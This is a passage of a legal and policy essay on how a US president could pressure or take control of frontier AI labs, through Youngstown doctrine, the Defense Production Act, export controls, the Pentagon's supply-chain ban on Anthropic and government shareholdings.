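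If a president seized Anthropic's data centres on Truman's theory, his lawyers would want the case in the zone of twilight. They could argue that frontier AI is new and that Congress has left the question open, since by the end of November 2026 it had not passed the limits the companies were asking for. Jackson's opinion would give them some support, because it says the inertia of Congress may "enable, if not invite" a president to act alone. But his reasoning about steel applies to other property too, because Congress has laws on how the government may take private property of any kind. A president who ignored those laws would probably be back at the lowest ebb. He would do better to use a statute, most likely the Defense Production Act.

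Suppose Congress has created a national AI project inside the Department of Energy and funded it to secure American leadership in the field, and the president orders it to put half its compute into models of his choosing. He is acting with Congress's authorisation, so his power is at its greatest and, as Justice Jackson wrote, anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden. His power would clearly fall to what Jackson called its "lowest ebb" only if the order violated a specific prohibition, such as a ban on using the project against domestic political opponents.

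The result could be more complicated if the project belonged to the armed forces. Jackson would have given the president "the widest latitude" in commanding them against the outside world, but not the same latitude to use them at home in a lawful domestic dispute. On that view, a president could redirect a military AI project against a foreign army almost at will, but would have a much weaker claim to authority if he used it against an opposition party. The distinction is difficult to apply to AI because the same model, running on the same chips, can be used for both purposes.

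### The tariff ruling of 2026

President Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held, again by six to three, that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority found no statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff.

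Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices went further and applied the "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to use clear language to delegate a power of great consequence. They refused to exempt emergency statutes. Roberts noted that, on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president once he had declared an emergency. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. But majorities of the Court had applied the doctrine in earlier cases. Roberts pointed out that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument about emergency statutes in 2023, when it blocked Biden's plan to cancel student debt.

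The ruling makes it harder to argue that IEEPA or section 706 lets the president run a laboratory. If "regulate" doesn't include taxing, a judge may doubt that "direct and compel" includes choosing what a company trains. But the majority declined to define the limits of the president's power over imports, and tariffs are a special case because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. A president who only blocked an AI company's foreign dealings would probably win in court, since presidents have used IEEPA that way for decades.

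Trump kept the tariffs for more than a year after his first orders in February 2025. Lower courts ruled against them but paused their own rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Although courts can order a refund of tariffs, they have no way to reverse what a captor has already done with a model. Even the 55 days that Truman held the steel mills in 1952 would give a captor time to retrain an existing model to drop its rules and use it as he planned. A judge could prevent much of this by freezing the project in the first week, but the steel mills stayed in government hands throughout the appeal.

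### A faster test: South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's legislature showed it could act much faster than a court. At about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television and accused the opposition of paralysing the state. A decree from the army general in command took effect at 11 p.m. It banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly and the parties, put the press under military control, outlawed strikes and allowed arrests without a warrant.

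Under the South Korean constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of the Assembly demands it. Members rushed to the building, some of them climbing the fence to get past the police. At about 1 a.m., roughly two and a half hours after the announcement, 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law, and nobody voted against. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m.

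Soldiers could have prevented the vote. Special forces had flown in by helicopter and broken windows to enter the building, where parliamentary staff held them off with furniture and fire extinguishers. Their commanding general later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. The general didn't carry out the order. Another officer had delayed the helicopters because nobody would tell him what they were for, and a colonel kept reinforcements waiting on the far side of the river. Many soldiers in the building moved slowly and avoided using force.

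When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, by eight votes to none, it credited the quick end of martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. In February 2026, fourteen months after the attempt, the Seoul Central District Court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. The courts played no part in stopping martial law on the night he declared it.

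An American Congress that moved as fast as South Korea's National Assembly would still face a veto. Yoon also announced his plan on television, which allowed the Assembly to vote against it that night, and he depended on thousands of people to carry it out, several of whom stalled. A president who misused an AI project would not have to announce it and might need only a few dozen engineers.

### When the president already commands the project

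Truman needed legal authority to seize the steel mills because he didn't already control them. A president who wants control of a private AI company is in the same position. He has to declare an emergency or find another statute that authorizes the takeover, disclose at least part of what he is doing, and expect a lawsuit from owners who have lost something valuable.

Most of the requirements of emergency law don't apply if the project is already part of the executive branch. The president, or the secretary who runs the department, can change the project's priorities with a memo. He doesn't have to proclaim an emergency or tell Congress which power he is using, and his order doesn't lapse after a year. Commandeering the project might therefore never involve emergency law, the part of the legal system that people watch most closely for signs of a self-coup.

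A lawsuit is also less likely. The steel companies that sued in 1952 and the small businesses and states that challenged the tariffs all had property or money at stake. The engineers in a federal project don't own the weights. Since *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), courts have usually barred individual members of Congress from suing solely on the ground that the president has taken power from Congress. People the project had spied on could sue, but they would first have to learn of the spying.

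The president would still be subject to ordinary law. Officials may spend money only for the purposes Congress approved, and wiretapping and election laws apply to federal employees. A simple majority in either house of Congress can also refuse next year's funding, which is far easier than overriding a veto. But a refusal takes effect only when the current money runs out, and legislators have to know enough about the project to want to stop it.

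The asymmetry would be smaller in the joint venture that Aschenbrenner expected, with cloud companies and laboratories as partners. The partners would still own data centres and have contracts, so if a president broke the terms, they might have standing to sue and the money to do so. But they would also depend on the government for most of their business, which could make them reluctant to go to court.

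## Defense production orders and the seizure of companies

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets a president decide which orders a company fills first, but it doesn't let him run the company. The original act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War, came closer to that because Title II allowed the government to requisition property. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, notes that Congress let Title II expire in 1953, along with the powers to cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit. Three of the seven original titles survive. They could help a captor obtain compute and frighten managers, but they are a weak basis for deciding how a laboratory trains its models.

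### What the act still allows

Title I of the Defense Production Act covers priorities and allocations. Under the priority power, an agency places a "rated order", a contract that the supplier must accept and fill before any unrated order. Orders rated DX, the rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI supplies, go ahead of those rated DO. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon estimates that it places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, so one more would not attract much attention. The broader allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities among their users.

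To issue an order under the Defense Production Act, the president only has to deem it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has repeatedly broadened the act's definition of national defense (Congressional Research Service, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*), and it now includes energy and critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that a wartime law has become a general tool of presidential economic intervention.

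The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two further findings the president must make to use Title I. The first is that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The statute requires these findings only for orders that control a material's general distribution in the civilian market. A president would need them to reallocate most of the country's AI chips, but an official probably wouldn't need them to reserve computing time for one military contract.

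Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to matter to an AI company, but its chief executive would take the prison term seriously. The government can also seek an injunction, and a company that defied it would be in contempt of court.

Under Title III, the president can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production that national defense requires. In October 2026, for example, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. A president could use the same power to pay for a favoured laboratory's power plants and data centres. But the laboratory could decline the money, and Congress has more control over this title than over Title I. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million normally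 need an act of Congress, though the president can waive some of the requirements in an emergency.

Several powers in Title VII would interest a captor. Section 705 lets the government demand reports, records and testimony, with the same maximum penalties for refusal. Section 708 lets competing firms cooperate under "voluntary agreements" and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. President Trump invoked it for munitions makers during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war*.

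Section 707 protects a company from liability for damages or penalties that result from obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This makes sense for a supplier that has to break a civilian contract to fill a military one. In 1976, a federal appeals court held that the protection could also apply to companies that comply with informal government pressure, in a case about airliners that McDonnell Douglas delivered late because of the Vietnam War. But the same protection would reassure a chief executive who had doubts about a president's order, because his lawyers could tell him that obeying carried little risk and that refusing might put him in prison. The immunity probably wouldn't cover a crime such as illegal wiretapping, since the act doesn't authorise the government to order one.

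### Safety reports from 2023 to 2025

The government has already used the DPA's information power on AI laboratories. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order, no longer in force, that used the DPA to make developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, report to the Commerce Department. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests.

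Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* on 29 January 2024 that the Biden administration was about to implement the reporting requirement. Companies had agreed on categories of tests but didn't yet have to meet a common standard. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

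The reports gave the government no power to block a model's release. A later president could still revive the reporting requirement to help plan a takeover, since the reports would list who holds each company's weights and how well they guard them.

### Whether the act is in force in December 2026

Titles I and III of the Defense Production Act, and most of Title VII, expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that the sections on immunity and voluntary agreements are permanent. The expiring parts lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived them in November, then extended them to 30 September 2026.

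Trump signed the current extension in early September 2026 as part of a stopgap budget law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, moved the DPA's expiry date to 11 December, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programmes the signed law extends. The expiring parts are therefore in force at the beginning of December 2026 but will lapse after 11 December unless Congress extends them again.

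A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act's expiring powers until 2031 and narrow Title I, so that the president could use the priority power only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The new condition would not stop many orders, because a president can declare a national emergency whenever he likes, though it would sometimes make him declare one publicly.

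### What a priority order could demand of an AI company

Suppose the Pentagon wants to train a model for war planning. It places a DX order with a cloud company for 100,000 AI chips for two years. The company has 200,000 and rents them all to one laboratory, which uses 120,000 to train its next model and 80,000 to serve customers. The company must accept the order because it already sells this service and the Pentagon is paying the usual price. The laboratory is left with 100,000 chips, so if it keeps serving its customers, it has only 20,000 for training. A three-month training run now takes eighteen months.

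An agency could also order access to a model that a laboratory already sells. If the agency accepts the laboratory's usual terms and asks only to be served before other customers, the laboratory has little basis for objecting.

Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. A supplier may also refuse to sell something that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A laboratory might use this last exception to refuse to sell the Pentagon an unreleased model. But the department can override any of these grounds, so they offer less protection when the president wants the model than when only a procurement officer does.

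An order to drop a usage limit is harder to judge. If the limit is only a clause in the contract, dropping it may take no engineering, since the laboratory can deliver the same model with the clause deleted. The government would argue that a truck maker doesn't tell the army where to drive its trucks. The laboratory would reply that the limit is one of its regular terms of sale. It could add that the regulations forbid treating rated orders worse than others, and that it is offering the army the same terms as everyone else.

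The government has a weaker case for ordering a laboratory to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests. The retrained model would arguably be a new product that the laboratory doesn't supply. The government could cite March 2020, when Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to have General Motors make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a partner, so that order didn't test whether the act could force an unwilling company to develop something new. The laboratory could also claim that its choices about what a model will say are protected speech. Courts have usually interpreted the act's priority power broadly, but those cases concerned goods and late deliveries.

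### The ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had a defense contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using its model Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it had no interest in either forbidden use, but it would not let a contractor decide which operations were acceptable.

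Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would end the contract. It also threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut the company out of defense work, or to use the DPA to compel it to cooperate. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, noted that Amodei had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

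On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The contradiction might have helped Anthropic in court, but Title I gives the president so much discretion that Anthropic could still have lost.

The legal arguments depended on what the Pentagon was demanding. If it wanted the existing Claude without the two clauses, it could have argued that it was buying a standard product and that national defense outweighed a supplier's preferences. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, the objections about new products and protected speech would have been much stronger. The Pentagon never had to choose, because it let the deadline pass without issuing a DPA order. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth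 announced the supply-chain designation, which led to lawsuits. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The threat did not change Anthropic's terms, but the Pentagon gave up very little by making it. A formal order would have given Anthropic something definite to challenge.

### Pressure on Nvidia's board

In November 2026, Pentagon leaders reportedly considered the DPA again, this time to influence who ran a company. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the administration wanted him back. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relays a Washington Post report that Hegseth and other officials discussed using the act to press for his return.

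The act gives the president no power over a private company's personnel. But an official told the Post that the government could make Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects. This would have left Nvidia with less to sell at a profit, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia to*. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act to bring Jensen*, the story relies on three anonymous sources, and an unnamed Pentagon official said the conversations never happened. It is unclear whether anyone passed a threat on to Nvidia, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board didn't see one. Still, the reported reasoning would be useful to a captor, because a chip company or laboratory can't easily prove why an order was issued.

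### Seizing a plant in wartime

Two older laws let the government take over a factory. The first, which goes back to the National Defense Act of 1916, applies in war or when war is imminent. The president, acting through the secretary of defense, may order military supplies from a manufacturer. If the owner refuses to fill the order, give it precedence or charge a reasonable price, the government may seize the plant immediately.

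Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 allows the president, even in peacetime, to seize "any plant, mine, or other facility" whose owner refuses certain government orders. The orders must be for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. A person who disobeys can go to prison for up to three years.

These laws can substitute for the DPA. The DPA lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, when the United States was preparing for and then fighting the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order that used the two older laws to keep giving military orders priority. A president might therefore still have the power to prioritize orders if the DPA lapsed in December 2026.

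Congress wrote both laws with factories and mines in mind, and neither fits an AI laboratory well. A data centre might count as a "facility", but a model is much less clearly an "article" or "material". A model that the laboratory also sells to the public isn't exclusively for the armed forces, although one trained to military specifications might be. Both laws also allow a seizure only after the company has refused an order. Truman skipped the 1948 law's procedure, which counted against him in the steel case. President Wilson had better authority when he took over the railways in 1917, because a law that Congress passed in 1916 covered transport in wartime.

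### Paying for what the government takes

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can't take private property for public use without paying "just compensation". Ackerman's plan to use the DPA to confiscate property without payment would therefore face a constitutional obstacle in addition to the expiry of Title II.

Courts usually award the market value of what the owner has lost. For a temporary seizure, they award a fair rent. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had occupied an Omaha laundry for several years, and the Supreme Court held that the owner could also claim for the value of the customers it lost. A laboratory's claim could be far larger, because its customers would have left and its models would be out of date by the time it got its data centres back. Model weights probably count as property, since the Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus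 v. Monsanto* (1984).

The government usually pays the owner only after a lawsuit, which may last years. If a statute authorised the taking, the owner can generally sue for money but can't stop it. A standing appropriation called the Judgment Fund pays such awards without a new vote in Congress. The cost might deter an American president less than a finance minister in another country, because the president could be out of office before payment is due.

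Customers of a seized company may get no compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for 1918. Omnia, which had a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply, sued for its loss. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had frustrated the contract but hadn't taken it. A laboratory that rents its compute could be in the same position if the Pentagon reserved its cloud provider's chips. The provider would still get paid, and section 707 would protect it from the laboratory's claims.

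A laboratory with a long lease on a whole data centre would have a better argument for compensation. In *International Paper v. United States* (1931), the Court awarded compensation to a paper mill that lost its right to draw water when the government requisitioned the output of a power company at Niagara Falls.

### Creating a single project through allocation

The Defense Production Act doesn't let the president merge companies, but he could use it to leave only one able to train frontier models. He would first find that AI chips are scarce and essential to national defense. The Commerce Department could then make cloud companies set aside capacity for the chosen project, direct chip suppliers to serve it first, and cap other laboratories' compute. The *AI 2027* scenario describes a president using the act to concentrate compute in a similar way. Allocation orders are rare, and the best-known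 recent one was much smaller. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

The other laboratories would keep their weights and staff. They could continue selling their existing models if they had enough chips, but they would fall behind. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government couldn't order their researchers to move. Many would probably apply to the project anyway, because it would be the only place where they could still do frontier work. The laboratories could also pool their research under a voluntary agreement, with the antitrust protection of section 708. A full merger would need separate approval from antitrust officials, who work for the president.

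These steps would be hard to hide. Laboratories that lost their compute would sue, their customers would complain, and the president would have to defend his findings about scarcity in court. The courts might rule that Congress did not intend the allocation power to be used to eliminate a company's competitors, especially after the tariff decision of February 2026. But they would be reviewing how the president divided up the chips. He could lawfully create a consolidated project without gaining command of it, because its managers would still hold the weights, choose how to train the model, and control the accounts and logs.

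The president would decide how much compute the project received next quarter, and its managers would have nowhere else to get it. If he privately asked them for an account on a version of the model without safeguards, the request would not appear in any allocation order, and rival laboratories suing over their lost chips might never hear of it.

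## Export controls, supplier bans and government shareholdings

An American president can put heavy pressure on an AI company without seizing it. In 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, and the Pentagon banned the company from its supply chain. Trump also talked about taking shares in AI firms and persuaded six technology companies to sign a safety accord. Only the export controls and the supplier ban were legally binding.

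### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure. At about 1 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, officials told the company to withdraw both models, citing a national security threat that they didn't describe. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) relays an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply or face licensing restrictions. Axios relied on one source familiar with the matter, who also said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

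Anthropic asked what the threat was. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order applied until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it.

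Lutnick gave no reason for the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon. As Anthropic described it, the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders had little government evidence to check its account against.

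The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), so Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking users abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The R Street Institute noted that users sign up without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location. An American could also have passed Fable's answers to a foreigner without breaking any term of the directive.

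The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco, so some of the people who worked on the models could no longer lawfully use them without a licence. Employees with green cards may have been exempt, since export regulations normally exempt permanent residents. A captor might find the restriction on foreign employees especially useful, because he could keep a laboratory's foreign researchers away from its newest model without dismissing any of them or explaining why.

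The government began to relent in late June, when it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to DW. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that in exchange Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, including proactively finding and fixing security problems, and to work with the government on ways of assessing its models. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. He may have meant only the security work, but the word is vague enough that an official could use it to justify much more.

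### Doubts about the legal basis

The Commerce Department's main power over exports of civilian technology comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its penalties are much harsher than those under the Defense Production Act. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* names two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence. HEAL Security is a minor site, but Bloomberg, which saw the letter, also reported that Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that a hostile army could use for intelligence.

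Commerce often sends private notices of this kind, known as "is-informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually stop a chip company from supplying particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

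It is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. When a customer in Paris asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer reaches France. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the Commerce Department did not clearly have that power already.

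The government could argue that a model's answers are controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build things like cyberattack tools. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and didn't mention individual answers. Commerce's export bureau has also said that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing technology. The essay suggests that Commerce could have tried adding the models to its list of controlled items instead.

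Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. If officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and examine the technical details later. This is a good argument for the first few days, since a working jailbreak can spread quickly, but a weaker one for keeping the models restricted for 18 days, unless the flaw was worse than Anthropic said.

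Just Security also reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Amazon's discovery offers an innocent explanation for the timing, but it doesn't explain why Commerce acted against only one company if rival models could do the same things. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it uses a transparent process set out in statute.

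Commerce withdrew the restriction before any court ruled on these arguments. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. Anthropic would probably have had to show that Lutnick had plainly exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution.

### The Pentagon's supplier ban

The dispute with the Pentagon had begun over Anthropic's refusal to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, about an hour before the deadline in Hegseth's ultimatum, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company.

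Hegseth's announcement could have cut Anthropic off from much of its compute if he had been able to enforce it. Amazon and Google supply that compute and are also Pentagon contractors, so they might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon's formal orders in March were narrower. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes an order to remove Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days and a ban on contractors using them in Pentagon work.

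The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage a product, add harmful functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
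| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Judge permanently blocked the designation, 27 August | Court upheld the designation by two votes to one, 25 September |

The California judge held that the first statute didn't cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she also found no credible threat behind the designation. In her view, the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the ruling also permanently blocked Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

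In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague read the second statute much more broadly. They held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could offer updates.

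The Pentagon said it had reason to worry about Claude's reliability. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the court's account of an Anthropic executive who raised concerns about using Claude in an overseas mission. Military officials and the contractor supplying the software feared that Claude might stop working and put lives at risk. That fear is a sensible reason to buy a different product, but it doesn't clearly justify declaring Anthropic a security risk, since the Pentagon could have just ended its own contract.

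The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The Washington majority found that the designation resulted from the failed negotiations, not from Anthropic's public statements. It excused the lack of advance notice because the situation was urgent, with war against Iran days away. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach almost any government contractor. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Such requests usually fail, but Morse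 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the court had not decided, and the ban on Anthropic in Pentagon work remained in force.

The dispute cost Anthropic little in direct government revenue. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, while by May its sales were running at more than $47 billion a year. Some defense contractors stopped using Claude, but the publicity helped make it the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies on its classified networks. The Pentagon would have had much less freedom to exclude Anthropic if the company had been the country's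 only frontier laboratory.

The Washington ruling may still affect how companies train their models. If a model's built-in refusals can get its developer banned from Pentagon work, a company that wants military contracts has a reason to train a version that refuses less, even without a government order.

### Government shareholdings

Trump has already taken government stakes in large companies. In 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, using money Intel was already due to receive from federal programmes. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. When TIME later asked Trump about similar investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

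In June, officials discussed having shares donated to the government. Thubron reports in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that the proceeds might fund a dividend for households. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested the idea to Trump in 2025. In July, OpenAI was reported to have discussed giving the government 5%. Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for such a transfer existed. Without one, the government would need a willing company or a new law.

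A small stake would give a president little formal control. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who choose the chief executive, so an owner of 5% can easily be outvoted. The half stake that Sanders proposed would usually be enough to decide who runs the company. OpenAI is an exception, because under its 2025 restructuring a nonprofit foundation appoints the board. A president who wanted to control OpenAI through shares would also have to change that arrangement.

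Special voting rights can matter more than the size of a stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI laboratory could include a veto over releasing a model or selling a data centre. The president couldn't use it to start a training run, but he could withhold his consent until the managers did something else he wanted.

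Thubron reports that critics worry the government would both own shares in AI companies and regulate them. If it owned part of OpenAI, for example, it could raise the value of its shares by restricting Anthropic. Even an official who restricted a rival only for safety reasons would find that hard to prove.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the one-page document, the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits" to check that their models behave as intended. These include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence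 Force"*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Some of the promises might already have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it might try to sue a company that advertised safety audits it never carried out.

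Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Trump's announcement gave the force no power to command a company, but its leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs. One can open an investigation, and another has influence over military technology contracts. A chief executive may therefore find it hard to refuse an informal request from the force, even if no law requires compliance.

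Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the January date to review compliance.

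These measures could make it harder for a company's managers to misuse a model, if the auditors have enough access and independence. They offer less protection against a president, because the accord does not legally limit what he may ask of a company, and the officials who follow its progress work for him.

### From stopping a model to steering it

None of these measures is publicly known to have given the government a laboratory's model weights or control of its training. Commerce could stop foreigners from using Fable, but the directive didn't entitle officials to a copy of it. The Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude and make its contractors do the same, but neither this power nor Commerce's let officials direct Anthropic's training.

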